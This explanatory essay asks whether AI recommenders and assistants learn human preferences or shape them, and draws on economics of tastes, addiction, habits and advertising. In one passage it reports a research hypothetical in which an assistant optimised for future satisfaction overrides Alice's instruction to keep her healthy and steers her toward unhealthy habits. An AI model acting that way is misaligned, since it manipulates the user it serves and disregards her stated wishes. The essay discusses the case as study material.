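# Do AI systems learn human preferences or shape them? Endogenous preferences and value learning

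## Preferences, choices and the question of what a system has learned

Value learning is AI research that tries to build systems that estimate what people want and act on that estimate. The evidence may come from what people do, such as skipping songs, or from what they say, such as rating a chatbot's answers. Recommender systems on video and shopping sites work this way, and so do many conversational assistants.

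The usual methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) object in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that people's preferences change, and that AI systems can be among the causes. Economists call a preference endogenous if the process that serves it has also produced or altered it. Endogenous preferences make a system's success hard to interpret. A music service may please a listener because it learned what she likes, because months of its playlists changed what she likes, or both.

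### What a preference is

Everyday speech does not clearly separate choices, preferences, beliefs, tastes and values. When a man buys soup at a lunch counter, his choice is the purchase, an act that a till can record. His preference is his ranking of the options, which may not show in the choice. He may rank the curry above the soup but buy the soup because he misread the board and thought the curry had run out. That thought is a belief, a view of how the world is, which can be true or false. If someone corrects him, he will switch dishes without changing how he ranks them. Economists use "taste" for the part of a preference that remains after accounting for prices, income, skill and information. If both dishes are the same price and he knows exactly what is in them, he still picks the curry because he enjoys the heat. A value is a standard that he would cite as a reason and want to live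 up to. For example, he may think it wrong to kill animals for food, even on days when the roast chicken smells better than anything else on the counter.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone and weighs one thing against another. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed dropping the mental part and defining preference by choice alone. By that definition, a man who chooses soup at a counter prefers soup. Most economists have not gone that far, but they still infer preferences from choices and call these revealed preferences.

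The alternative is to ask people what they prefer, which yields stated preferences. But Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note that people may not answer honestly and that the wording of a question can change their answers. According to *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), a star rating can also depend on the exact question, the rater's mood, the available reference points and how long ago the rater watched the film, so it is a mistake to treat it as one true degree of preference.

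Even a perfectly measured preference doesn't include the reasons behind it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preference a "thin" concept because it encodes only that one option ranks above another. Values such as health or honesty have more content, and on their account people construct preferences from values and other reasons. These reasons matter when a system has to predict a choice in a new situation. The man's ranking of vegetable curry above soup is little help in predicting whether he would order the chicken curry, whereas his objection to killing animals would make the prediction much easier.

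### How a system represents what people want

To compute with preferences, economists and engineers turn them into numbers. A utility function gives each option a number, which is higher for options the person ranks higher. If someone ranks curry above soup and soup above going hungry, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 0, or 90, 5 and 1 if only the order matters. A reward function also gives each outcome a number, but developers use it to train an AI system to make that number large. They may write the function by hand (one point per click, say) or estimate it from human behaviour, hoping that it tracks somebody's utility.

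A policy is the rule by which the system picks its action in each situation, for instance "after two cooking videos, offer a third". The horizon is how many future steps the system takes into account when it maximises reward. With a horizon of $H$ steps, training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

$$R_0 + R_1 + \dots + R_{H-1}$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$. If $H = 1$ the system is myopic, and its best policy is to offer whichever video is likeliest to get a click right now. If $H = 100$, the choice of video also depends on what it does to the next 99 clicks, and that can include what it does to the viewer.

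A recommender system picks a few items for each user from a catalogue too large to browse, often without the user having typed a query. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) compares it to a personal shopper who preselects items so that the customer has only a handful to consider. The system logs what the user does with the selection, updates its estimate of what the user prefers and selects again. Most of its evidence is behaviour. Franklin and colleagues report that the industry has largely moved away from systems that use stated ratings, because ratings predict behaviour less well. Many systems also use data from other people, on the assumption that users with similar histories or backgrounds have similar preferences. A commercial recommender aims for the behaviour its owner wants, such as a purchase or a longer visit, which need not be what the user would rank highest.

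A reward model is a reward function that developers estimate from human choices, ratings or comparisons. For a conversational assistant, people commonly read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers then fit a statistical model that tends to give higher scores to the answers people picked, and train the assistant to produce answers that score well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that this method usually assumes people sometimes pick the worse option, but do so less often the wider the gap between the two. Carroll and colleagues stress that the scores also reflect whatever else influenced the judges at the time, including beliefs, passing moods and biases. Someone who applied the same kind of inference to an unskilled chess player's moves, assuming he plays competently, might conclude that he wants to lose.

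Both kinds of system are most reliable when preferences are exogenous, meaning that they form outside the process that serves them. A shopper who was vegetarian before she installed a grocery app has a preference exogenous to the app. If she comes to like oat milk because the app put it at the top of the page for two months, that preference is endogenous. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) observes that the classic economic theory of mechanism design, which studies rules for auctions and similar institutions, generally assumes that preferences do not change. Users of a recommender often know too little of the catalogue to have fully formed preferences about it, and using the system helps to form them.

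Whether a preference is exogenous or endogenous depends on which process one is considering. The shopper's vegetarianism may be exogenous to the app even if it came entirely from her friends. It also depends on what would have happened without that process, which nobody observes. She might have discovered oat milk without the app. Carroll and colleagues explicitly compare a person's preferences with how they would have evolved without the system, which one can call natural preference change, and count any difference as influence. Influence in this sense need not be bad, since teaching software or a therapy chatbot may be largely intended to change the person.

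### Four explanations of one click record

Suppose a woman uses a video app every day. In her first week, 20% of her clicks go to cooking videos. Three months later, 60% do. At least four explanations are possible.

Perhaps she has not changed, and the system's estimate of her preferences has improved. She may have liked cooking videos all along, and the app offered her more of them as it gathered evidence that she did.

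Or she became more skilled through practice, and can now follow and use a video on puff pastry that was useless to her in the first week. Economists treat skill built up this way as "consumption capital", which changes what a person gets from the same good without changing her tastes.

A change of belief would also change what she watches. She may have read that cooking at home would halve her food bill. Her liking for the videos themselves has not changed, and if the claim turned out to be false, she would presumably go back to what she watched before.

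Finally, her taste may have changed. Her skill, beliefs and budget are the same, but she now enjoys watching people cook more than she used to.

Some invented numbers show how little her clicks help us decide between these possibilities. Suppose the app offers her 140 videos a week. In the upper half of the table, she clicks on 30% of the cooking videos she sees and 20% of the others throughout, and only the mix on offer changes. In the lower half, the mix stays the same and her behaviour changes.

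| | Cooking videos offered | Clicks on cooking | Other videos offered | Clicks on others | Cooking share of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the estimate improved, first week | 20 | 6 | 120 | 24 | 20% |
| Only the estimate improved, last week | 70 | 21 | 70 | 14 | 60% |
| Only the user changed, first week | 70 | 6 | 70 | 24 | 20% |
| Only the user changed, last week | 70 | 21 | 70 | 14 | 60% |

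The clicks are the same in both halves, 6 and 24 at the start and 21 and 14 at the end. A platform could tell the halves apart by logging what the app offered. The log would not show whether her skill, her beliefs or her taste had changed, because a change in any of them can have the same effect on how often she clicks on what she sees. To find out, one could test her cooking, ask her what she believes about her food bill, or correct that belief and see whether the clicks fall back.

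The explanations can also be true together, and these mixed cases cause the trouble. Suppose the app correctly infers that she has some liking for cooking videos, and raises their number from 20 to 50 out of 140. At her old click rates, cooking would rise to about 45% of her clicks. But as she watches more of the videos, she tries a recipe, gets better at cooking and begins to look forward to the next video, until she clicks on 27 of the 50 instead of 15, which brings the share to 60%. The app learned a preference she already had in the first week, helped to strengthen it by showing her more cooking videos, and then learned the stronger preference.

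*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) starts from the observation that recommenders often change people's preferences by trying to learn them. Franklin and colleagues draw on psychology that makes this plausible. Preference and behaviour cause each other, so people often do a thing before they like it. Practice builds skill, and people on average prefer activities that come easily to them, so becoming more skilled can change their tastes. The authors present this as a preliminary framework, and it does not establish how large the effect is on any actual platform. But it does mean that in the mixed case, accurate prediction is no evidence that the app left her preferences alone, since its estimate may be accurate every week because it follows those preferences as they change.

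### Alice and her assistant

Who is right matters little for cooking videos, but it does matter in an example from Carroll and colleagues. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

Her new request is much the same kind of evidence as a click, and can be interpreted in similar ways. Perhaps the old instruction was never a good guide to what she wanted. She may have learned to fit an occasional burger into a sensible diet, had good news from her doctor, or come to care less about her health. She may just be hungry tonight and expect to regret it tomorrow.

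Carroll and colleagues then suppose that training has optimised the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health turns out to raise her satisfaction more than continually encouraging her to eat well, so the best policy under that objective is to ignore her original wishes and support her unhealthy habits. They stipulate that this works and that Alice ends up truly satisfied, so a survey of her satisfaction would find nothing wrong. The assistant correctly estimates what she now wants, but she wants it partly because of what the assistant did.

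The case raises the question of whether the system has learned a preference that Alice had anyway or one that its own conduct helped to produce. It also raises the question of which of Alice's preferences the system should serve, when the Alice who gave the original instruction might be horrified by the outcome and the later Alice is content with it. Her instruction was partly about her later wants, which she did not want the system to obey. Franklin and colleagues call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference. They think any account of serving people well has to include meta-preferences, but that a weak one should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Better estimates of Alice's preferences would not settle which ones to serve. Carroll and colleagues formally analyze cases in which a person's reward function can change from one step to the next. They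 assume throughout that all the reward functions she might come to have are known, along with what leads to each, and still find no neat rule for choosing among them.

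## The economic view that tastes are stable

Only one of the four explanations for the woman's click record involves a change of taste, and George Stigler and Gary Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, advise economists to do without it. The Latin title means that there is no disputing about tastes. Stigler and Becker take this to mean that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which don't change from year to year and are the same for everyone. The maxim is usually taken to mean that an argument should stop once it comes down to a difference of taste. They think that if a person behaves differently this year, or differently from her neighbour, the economist should keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes.

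Stigler and Becker accept that people come to love opera and lose interest in comics, but they argue that stable tastes are more basic than a liking for either. If they are right, a video app could change what its users know, what they can do and what they watch, but not these basic tastes.

### Commodities and their hidden prices

In ordinary consumer theory, a household gets utility from the goods it buys. In the version that Stigler and Becker use, the household turns those goods into something else, and gets its utility from the result. They call the results "commodities", which is confusing, because the word usually means wheat or oil. A concert ticket is a market good. The commodity is music appreciation, which the listener produces from the ticket, an evening of her time and whatever she knows about music. Formally, a household maximises

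$$U(Z_1, \dots, Z_m), \qquad Z_i = f_i(\text{goods}, \text{time}, \text{skill}, \text{other inputs})$$

where each $Z_i$ is a commodity and each $f_i$ describes how the household produces it. The utility function $U$ stays the same throughout a person's life and, in the strong form of the thesis, from one person to the next. Everything that changes has to enter through the production of the $Z_i$ or through the household's resources.

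Music appreciation is not sold in shops, but it has a shadow price, which is what it costs the household to produce one more unit, including the value of the time. Suppose a woman earns 20 an hour and gets 2 units of appreciation from an hour of listening, so each unit costs her 10. After some years she notices things in the music that she used to miss, and an hour yields 4 units, so each unit costs her 5. She now consumes more music appreciation because its shadow price has halved, just as she would buy more strawberries if their price halved.

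Her skill comes from having listened before. In the model, the appreciation $M_j$ that she produces in period $j$ depends on her listening time $t_j$ and her stock of music capital $S_j$, and that stock depends on past appreciation and on her education $E_j$:

$$M_j = M(t_j, S_j), \qquad S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \dots, E_j)$$

This stock is what Stigler and Becker call consumption capital. It also complicates the price, because listening today makes later listening more productive. The full shadow price is

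$$\pi_j = \frac{w}{MP_j} - A_j$$

where $w$ is her wage, $MP_j$ is the appreciation that one more hour yields, and $A_j$ is the value of the time she will save later thanks to the capital she builds now. If one more unit of appreciation saves a beginner time worth 3 in later years, it really costs her 7 and not 10.

The term $A_j$ shrinks as she ages, since she has fewer years left in which to use what she learns. Young listeners should therefore spend more time listening than they would for the present pleasure alone, and the habit may weaken in old age. Stigler and Becker explain attachment to custom similarly. An old man may keep to the ways he knows because he has too little time left for learning new ones to be worth the effort, while his granddaughter, who has the same tastes, finds the change worthwhile.

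### Heroin and the price of euphoria

Stigler and Becker call the music habit a "beneficial" addiction because past consumption adds to the stock of capital. In a "harmful" addiction, past consumption reduces that stock. Their example is euphoria, a commodity that a user produces from heroin. The more euphoria he has had, the less he gets from the next dose, so the shadow price of euphoria rises. A forward-looking user also adds the future loss of capital to that price, whereas a music listener can subtract a future gain.

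Whether he uses more or less heroin depends on how strongly his demand for euphoria responds to its price. Demand is elastic if total spending on the commodity moves in the opposite direction to its price, and inelastic if it moves in the same direction. In the invented figures below, an hour and a dose each cost 20, and the effects on later capital are left out for simplicity.

| | Price of a unit | Units of appreciation or euphoria | Hours or doses |
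|---|---|---|---|
| Music, beginner | 10 | 10 | 5 hours |
| Music, practised, elastic demand | 5 | 30 | 7.5 hours |
| Music, practised, inelastic demand | 5 | 16 | 4 hours |
| Heroin, new user | 5 | 20 | 5 doses |
| Heroin, later, inelastic demand | 10 | 16 | 8 doses |
| Heroin, later, elastic demand | 10 | 6 | 3 doses |

The practised listener gets more appreciation whether her demand is elastic or inelastic, but she spends more time listening only if it is elastic. The heroin user gets less euphoria in either case. If his demand is inelastic, he increases his use from 5 doses to 8, and his euphoria still falls from 20 units to 16. On Stigler and Becker's account, he values euphoria exactly as he did before but needs more heroin to get it, though most people would say that his taste for heroin had grown. They conclude that inelastic demand causes his growing use, and that the usual explanation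 reverses cause and effect.

Stigler and Becker add that someone who takes heroin having accurately foreseen the consequences is better off than he would be if somebody had prevented him. This follows almost directly from their assumptions. He compared all the lives open to him, including those without heroin, and chose the one with the highest utility, so removing an option cannot help him. But they assume that his foresight is accurate. A user who expected the tenth dose to feel like the first did not choose the life he got, so it does not follow that prevention would make him worse off. They also use "harmful" only for an addiction's effect on capital, so an addiction can be harmful in their sense without being unwise.

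### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, worked the idea out more fully. In their model a person's utility at any moment depends on an addictive good $c$, on everything else $y$, and on a stock $S$ left by past consumption of $c$. The stock grows with consumption and fades at a rate $\delta$:

$$\dot S = c - \delta S$$

In Becker and Murphy's model, consuming a harmful good builds up a burden, $S$, whereas in the earlier model it ran down a useful stock. A larger $S$ lowers the satisfaction from a given amount, which is how they represent tolerance. A good is potentially addictive for someone if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later.

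Two forces pull against each other. Past smoking makes another cigarette more worth having, but it also raises the full price, because further damage costs more when there is already a lot of it. With the simplest (quadratic) functions, the first force wins when

$$(\sigma + 2\delta)\,\alpha_{cS} > -\alpha_{SS}$$

Here $\alpha_{cS}$ measures how much the stock raises the value of one more cigarette, $-\alpha_{SS}$ measures how steeply the marginal harm rises as the stock grows, and $\sigma$ is the rate at which she discounts the future. A person who discounts the future heavily meets the condition more easily, so Becker and Murphy expect addicts to be more present-oriented than other people.

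If the addiction is strong enough, there is a threshold level of stock. A smoker below it drifts towards giving up, and one above it smokes more and more, perhaps until she settles at a high level. So we would expect most people to smoke either very little or a lot, and Becker and Murphy cite cigarettes and cocaine as goods that fit. A passing event can also have a permanent effect. A soldier who takes heroin under the stress of war may build up enough stock to stay addicted after the war, although he would have abstained at home. Most American veterans who had used drugs in Vietnam stopped after they came home, but many did not. In the model, the soldier's utility function is the same before, during and after the war.

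Unlike the general thesis about tastes, this model makes a testable prediction. Suppose a government announces that it will raise the tax on cigarettes next year. A smoker who plans ahead cuts down now, because she expects to smoke less later and a large stock of past consumption will then be less useful to her. A myopic smoker carries on until the price goes up. Becker and Murphy present the effect of expected price rises as a major way to tell the two kinds of smoker apart.

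They also point to the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, which by one estimate had cut cigarette consumption per head by 34% eleven years later. A drop that large is hard to explain if most smokers ignored the future. But a smoker can take a health warning seriously without following an optimal plan for the rest of her life, so this is better evidence against complete myopia than for the full model. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, estimated demand separately by age and education, and found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more myopically than the others. The foresight assumption is therefore weakest for the young, which is a problem because the argument about prevention leaves out people who don't foresee an addiction.

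Critics also objected that rational addicts should be happy, whereas many real addicts are miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because something bad has happened to them, such as a divorce, and that they would be even unhappier without the drug. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both will do so once they find a way whose long-term benefits sufficiently outweigh the short-term drawbacks.

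This reading of such remarks is coherent, but it can hardly account for a person in conflict with her own wants. Other economists had modelled the addict as two personalities that take turns in control, one of whom joins Alcoholics Anonymous to restrain the other. When Alice tells her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, she looks more like one personality restraining another than like a person following one consistent plan.

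### Advertising and created wants

The question of whether producers create the wants they satisfy predates all of these models. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, argued that in rich countries they increasingly do. They do so passively when one household buys a car and its neighbours begin to want one, and actively when they advertise. Galbraith thought even odd wants could be worth satisfying. If demons gave a man a sudden passion for silk shirts every morning, it would make sense to find him shirts. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and every shirt stirred them up further, he might ask whether he should get rid of some demons instead of getting more shirts.

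If production creates the wants it satisfies, a society that produces more may be no better off. Galbraith took the power of advertising as evidence that the wants it creates are not urgent, since a hungry person does not need an advertisement to want food.

In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), the Austrian-school economist Friedrich Hayek agreed that almost all wants come from living among other people, but denied that this makes them unimportant. He thought the innate wants probably went no further than food, shelter and sex. Nobody would want novels if nobody wrote them, but it does not follow that literature is worth little. Schools try to give pupils a taste for poetry that they would not otherwise have had, and few people think poetry is worth less because of it.

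Hayek also objected that no single producer can decide what people want. Producers as a group help to shape wants, but each competes with the rest and with everything else that influences the buyer, including the example of friends. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. His reply therefore depends partly on people being able to see rival offers. It has less force where one company chooses which offers a person sees, as with a recommender system, although the user still has friends and other sources.

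Stigler and Becker disagreed with Galbraith at an earlier step. They saw no need to suppose that advertising changes tastes at all, because it changes what people know, or think they know, and thereby the shadow price of a commodity. In their simplest case, the amount of a commodity that a buyer gets from $x$ units of a product is

$$Z = g(A)\,x, \qquad \pi_Z = \frac{p_x}{g(A)}$$

where $A$ is the amount of advertising, $g(A)$ is how much of the commodity she believes each unit provides, and $p_x$ is the product's price. Take a bracelet that costs 100, bought for the social prestige it brings. If she believes that it brings 10 units of prestige, each unit costs her 10. If a campaign convinces her that it brings 20, a unit costs 5 and the bracelet becomes a bargain. Her taste for prestige has not changed.

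If fast cars and fine clothes also supply prestige at 10 a unit, the jeweller can now charge 200 for the bracelet and still sell it. This gives competitive firms a reason to advertise, which they lack in the usual textbook model, where buyers already know everything about the products. Stigler and Becker show that advertising may even pay better when competition among suppliers of the commodity is stronger. This surprising result supports their claim that assuming fixed tastes can help economists make discoveries.

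They allow that the knowledge may be "real or fancied". Suppose the campaign was false, and the bracelet brings only the 10 units it always did. The buyer has paid 200 for them, or 20 a unit. Her tastes did not change, but the market still served her badly, so the assumption of stable tastes does not answer Galbraith's worry about whether more production leaves people better off. It does change what one would look for. If she learns the truth and still wants the bracelet more than before, the defender of stable tastes must find a cause other than a mistaken belief, such as a skill she has acquired.

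### Whether anything could count against it

Some cause of that kind is nearly always available, which has worried critics. Gene Callahan, in a Mises Daily article also titled *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, objects that Stigler and Becker have defined changes of taste out of existence. If a man liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla now, they will say that his consumption capital has changed. Economists often distrust explanations based on taste because nobody can observe a taste. Nobody can observe consumption capital either, so Callahan thinks Stigler and Becker have replaced one unobservable thing with another.

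The economist Robert Pollak makes the point more formally in *Allocating Time*, where he notes that household production implies nothing beyond ordinary consumer theory unless one adds further assumptions. If there are as many commodities as goods, and a unit of each good produces one unit of its own commodity without taking any time, then utility over commodities is just utility over goods. The new theory therefore allows whatever the old one allowed. Rosenberg (1985), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, likewise calls Becker's theory a rearrangement, since Becker himself admits that one can derive the conventional theory from it.

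Stigler and Becker had anticipated some of this. They wrote that their thesis does not permit direct proof, and asked readers to judge it by how much it explains. Economists who can't explain a failed prediction by saying "her tastes changed" are less likely to stop looking for the cause too soon. They have to search for a skill, a belief or a cost that explains the behavior, and sometimes there is one. This seems sensible as advice for research, and the extra assumptions that Pollak asks for can make it testable. Becker and Murphy added some, and derived the prediction about expected tax rises.

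But a failed prediction would count against the added assumptions first. If smokers ignored every announced tax rise, an economist could drop the assumption of foresight and keep stable tastes. Stigler and Becker expected a tax on a harmful addictive good to have little effect on how much addicts use, while Becker and Murphy concluded that in the long run the demand for addictive goods tends to respond more to price than the demand for other goods. These claims can be partly reconciled, because in the long run higher prices also keep some people from starting. Still, tastes are fixed in both models, so the other assumptions must produce the difference. Marina Bianchi (2020), in *George Stigler*, argues that the approach is better evidence of how flexible rational choice theory is than of a richer understanding of how people choose, and this seems right about the general thesis.

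Tyler Cowen's 1989 critique, *Are All Tastes Constant and Identical?*, addresses two claims that need separate defences. Stigler and Becker built models to show how tastes could stay constant while behaviour changes. They offer little support for the claim that tastes are the same for everyone beyond asserting that assuming different tastes has never illuminated any significant behaviour. Callahan asks why, if the heroin user and the music lover have the same tastes, the heroin user doesn't take up music, which gets more rewarding with practice while heroin gets less so.

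The best reply is that the two people have different histories. One grew up with a piano and the other had a terrible year, and each now faces shadow prices that make it sensible to continue. Becker and Murphy's model allows for this, since stressful events can add to the stock of someone who has never used the drug. But they also explain addiction by differences in how heavily people discount the future, and Stigler and Becker had argued that stable preferences, consistently applied, imply no such discounting. Becker and Murphy suggest that old people may act as if they discounted simply because they have few years left, but this cannot explain why two people of the same age differ. So by 1988 Becker still defended the view that tastes are constant, but in practice he no longer relied on their being the same for everyone.

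Caplan (2003), in *Stigler–Becker versus Myers–Briggs*, defends explanations by taste against the complaint that differences in preference "explain everything and therefore nothing". He argues that the complaint holds only if no independent evidence constrains such explanations. The Myers–Briggs of the title is a personality questionnaire, which can give evidence about a person separately from the purchases being explained.

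The same standard seems fair for consumption capital. For the woman with the cooking videos, a test of her cooking could supply the independent evidence. If the test found no new skill, capital that showed up only in her clicks would be hard to distinguish from a taste. The field evidence of lasting changes in taste bears on how often that happens.

### Rising use and falling satisfaction

Neither pair of economists was writing about systems that learn from choices, so applying their models to such systems is an inference. Suppose an app records that a man's viewing has gone from 5 hours a week to 8. He may have become a better viewer who gets more out of every hour, like the listener with elastic demand. Or he may be like the heroin user, who gets less from 8 doses than he used to get from 5. A system that measures what he likes by hours watched would count both as success. A system that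 maximises listening time would also count it as a loss when the practised listener with inelastic demand cuts her time from 5 hours to 4, even though her appreciation rises from 10 units to 16.

Nobody's tastes change in any of these cases. A system can therefore leave a person worse off without changing her tastes, by making the thing she wants harder for her to produce. Detecting this requires evidence of what she gets from an hour, such as her own account, as well as the number of hours.

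## Evidence and theories of how preferences are formed

Stigler and Becker advised economists to hold tastes fixed and look for changes in prices, skills or beliefs. Many economists and psychologists think that what a person has consumed, the institutions she has lived under and even the act of choosing can also change her tastes.

A defender of stable tastes can often explain evidence that tastes change as the accumulation of skill or information. The two explanations may predict exactly the same behaviour but differ on whether the person is better off.

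### Habits

In a habit model, past consumption changes what a person gets from present consumption. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, gives a common form:

$$U_t = U(x_t, h_t), \qquad h_t = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \beta^j x_{t-j}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

Here $x_t$ is current consumption and $h_t$ is the habit stock, a sum of past consumption in which older amounts count for less. A larger habit stock lowers the satisfaction from a given amount of consumption, as in Becker and Murphy's model.

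Suppose a woman has 100 a month to spend on leisure. She spends $x$ on restaurants and $y$ on everything else. Her habit $h$ is half of what she spent on restaurants the month before, and her satisfaction is $(x-h)\,y$. In the first month she has no habit, so her best split is 50 and 50. The next month her habit is 25, and her best split is 62.5 on restaurants and 37.5 on the rest. If she keeps choosing the best split for each month alone, her restaurant spending rises towards about 67, although prices and her budget have not changed.

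She is myopic because she ignores how this month's dinners affect next month's habit. Robert Pollak, whose 1970 paper set out one of the standard habit models, called this a fundamental assumption of the theory. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker studied similar consumers in 1971. A woman who looked ahead and cared equally about every month would settle at 50. Her satisfaction would be 25 × 50, or 1,250 a month, compared with about 1,111 at the myopic woman's higher level.

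A defender of stable tastes can fully explain the far-sighted woman's behavior by treating the restaurant spending that exceeds her habit, $z = x - h$, as the commodity she really wants. One more unit of $z$ costs her 1 this month, 0.5 next month to make up for the stronger habit, 0.25 the month after, and so on, for a total shadow price of 2. Her taste for $z$ is fixed, so she spends half her budget on it and gets 25 units, the same number as in the habit model. As Jacobs recounts, Spinnewyn proved in 1981 that one can rewrite any model of rational habit formation in this way, counting the habit a person starts with as a loss of wealth.

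So if people foresee their habits, we can't distinguish a habit from a shadow price using any record of their purchases. The proof doesn't cover myopic consumers, and evidence on foresight is mixed. Pashardes found signs of it in British consumption data, while Muellbauer found signs of myopia in American data. Whether studies find habits at all also depends somewhat on the data. An early study of American demand found habit effects for most of the commodities it covered, and several later studies of individual households also found habit effects, but others found none.

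### Brands that people bring with them

Habits are hard to study in a single place, because a person may keep buying the same coffee only because local shops keep promoting it. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012) avoided this problem by studying Americans who had moved. They combined records of packaged-goods purchases with information about where each shopper had lived. Two people who shop in the same town face the same prices and choice of brands. If one of them grew up where a different coffee brand was the most popular and still tends to buy it, current conditions in the shops can't explain the difference.

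Past experience affected present purchases, and the effect was highly persistent. Brand preferences explain an estimated 40% of the geographic variation in market shares. Suppose a brand has 50% of the market in one city and 20% in another. If the average held for this brand, preferences would account for 12 of the 30 percentage points between them. The results also suggest that such preferences give established firms a lasting advantage and make it hard for new ones to enter.

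The design rules out differences in price and availability, the explanations Stigler and Becker would try first. It leaves information, since a shopper who knows that one brand is good may see no reason to risk money on another, and consumption capital, since she may have learned to cook with a particular sauce. Information could explain even a habit that lasts for decades, because she may never buy the one jar that would be enough to judge another brand. A blind tasting would help test these explanations. If she couldn't tell the brands apart and kept paying more for the familiar one after learning this, a defender of their view would have to propose another kind of capital, such as the memories the label brings back, and find evidence of it apart from her purchases.

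### Markets, states and upbringing

Samuel Bowles (1998) argued in *Endogenous Preferences* that institutions shape what people want as well as what they can get. He described several ways this happens. People may bargain harder when the experimenter describes a game as buying and selling. Paying someone for an act can weaken their other reasons for doing it. Institutions also affect which norms spread, what work people do, and who raises and teaches children.

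Prices can have a similar effect. Jacobs describes a model by Hahnel and Albert in which people adapt their preferences to whatever is cheap. If something distorts a price, their preferences adapt to the distorted price and make the distortion worse.

Differences in belief can easily explain some of this evidence. For example, a player who hears the word "seller" may expect a tougher opponent. Lasting differences between societies are harder to interpret, partly because societies also choose their institutions. A country with a large welfare state may have one because its people already wanted it.

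The division of Germany gave researchers a way round that problem, since communism in East Germany did not result from its people's preferences. In *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) compared East and West Germans after reunification, using surveys from 1997 and 2002. The surveys asked whether the state or private forces should be responsible for people's financial security in various situations. East Germans favoured the state more, even after the authors controlled for economic incentives, such as the fact that poorer people gain more from redistribution. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. East German attitudes were moving towards West German ones, and the authors calculated that full convergence would take one to two generations.

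*How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?* compares people who had stayed in their own part of the country, and finds that in 1997 East Germans wanted more from the state than West Germans did in all five areas covered: unemployment, sickness, families, old age and care. The gap was widest for unemployment. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, still found a difference 27 years after reunification, and convergence had slowed considerably. Their results for people born after reunification suggest that parents pass these preferences on to their children.

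This evidence is easier to reconcile with stable tastes than the brand evidence is. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, quotes the researchers' suggestion that decades of state intervention and indoctrination taught people that the state is essential to their well-being. That is a belief about how the world works, and an East German could hold it while having the same taste for security as a West German. The stronger effect among older people also fits this explanation, because they had longer to form the belief. Inheritance from parents poses little difficulty for it, since parents can pass on beliefs.

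The survey can't settle this, because a view about what the state should do mixes beliefs about what works with values about what people owe each other. Researchers would have to ask about the two separately, or test whether people's views change when they learn that private insurance works better than they thought. But the study shows that living under a system can change which policies people support. A government that cited this support to justify its system would be relying partly on an effect of the system.

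### Preferences that people choose

People mostly don't choose their habits or upbringing, but Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) model people as choosing their worldviews in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*. These worldviews then shape how people judge their experiences. For example, a person who expects to spend years in a small coastal town has a reason to develop a taste for sailing. Researchers have since used the model to simulate users of recommender systems.

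The difficulty is to say by whose standards she makes this choice. If she uses only her present ones, sailing looks dull and she has little reason to change. If she uses only the ones she would acquire, she will adopt whatever outlook is easiest to satisfy. Bernheim and colleagues let her use a mixture. One problem in their analysis is to choose a new outlook $\alpha'$, given a present outlook $\alpha$, so as to maximise

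$$(1-\lambda)\,U(\alpha', z(\alpha')) + \lambda\,U(\alpha, z(\alpha'))$$

where $z(\alpha')$ is what she will do once she has the new outlook, and $\lambda$ is the weight she gives to her present one. A low $\lambda$ means a flexible mindset.

Suppose that $\alpha$ runs from 0, for a pure theatre lover, to 1, for a pure sailor. The town has plenty of sailing and one small theatre, so a season of sailing is worth $10\alpha$ to her and a season of theatre $4(1-\alpha)$. She arrives with $\alpha = 0.2$, which makes sailing worth 2 and theatre 3.2. If she gives equal weight to her current outlook and the one she would adopt, becoming a pure sailor scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Becoming a pure theatre lover scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3.2 = 3.6, so she takes up sailing. If she gives her current outlook a weight of $\lambda = 0.9$, the scores are 2.8 and 3.28, and she stays with the theatre. In-between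 outlooks never do better than both extremes, as Bernheim and colleagues prove for this problem. A small change in what the town offers can therefore have no effect on her outlook or switch it from one extreme to the other.

Jacobs describes earlier models, by Ng and Wang and by Welsch, in which people also adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Adapting has drawbacks in these models, so people stop when the drawbacks of further change would outweigh the benefits. He thinks it is unrealistic to assume that anyone can do this freely and consciously. But people may reach much the same result without planning to, for instance by deciding that a job they couldn't get was not worth having.

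Stigler and Becker could say that the newcomer invests in sailing capital because sailing is cheap where she lives. Their account would also predict that she takes up sailing, but it would measure her gain with one utility function throughout, whereas the theory of chosen preferences lets her count satisfactions that she doesn't yet value. The difference matters in practice if a company decides what the town offers. Anyone who controls the options a person expects to have gives her a reason to change her outlook, and if she is flexible enough, she will change it and be pleased with the result.

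### Prices from a social security number

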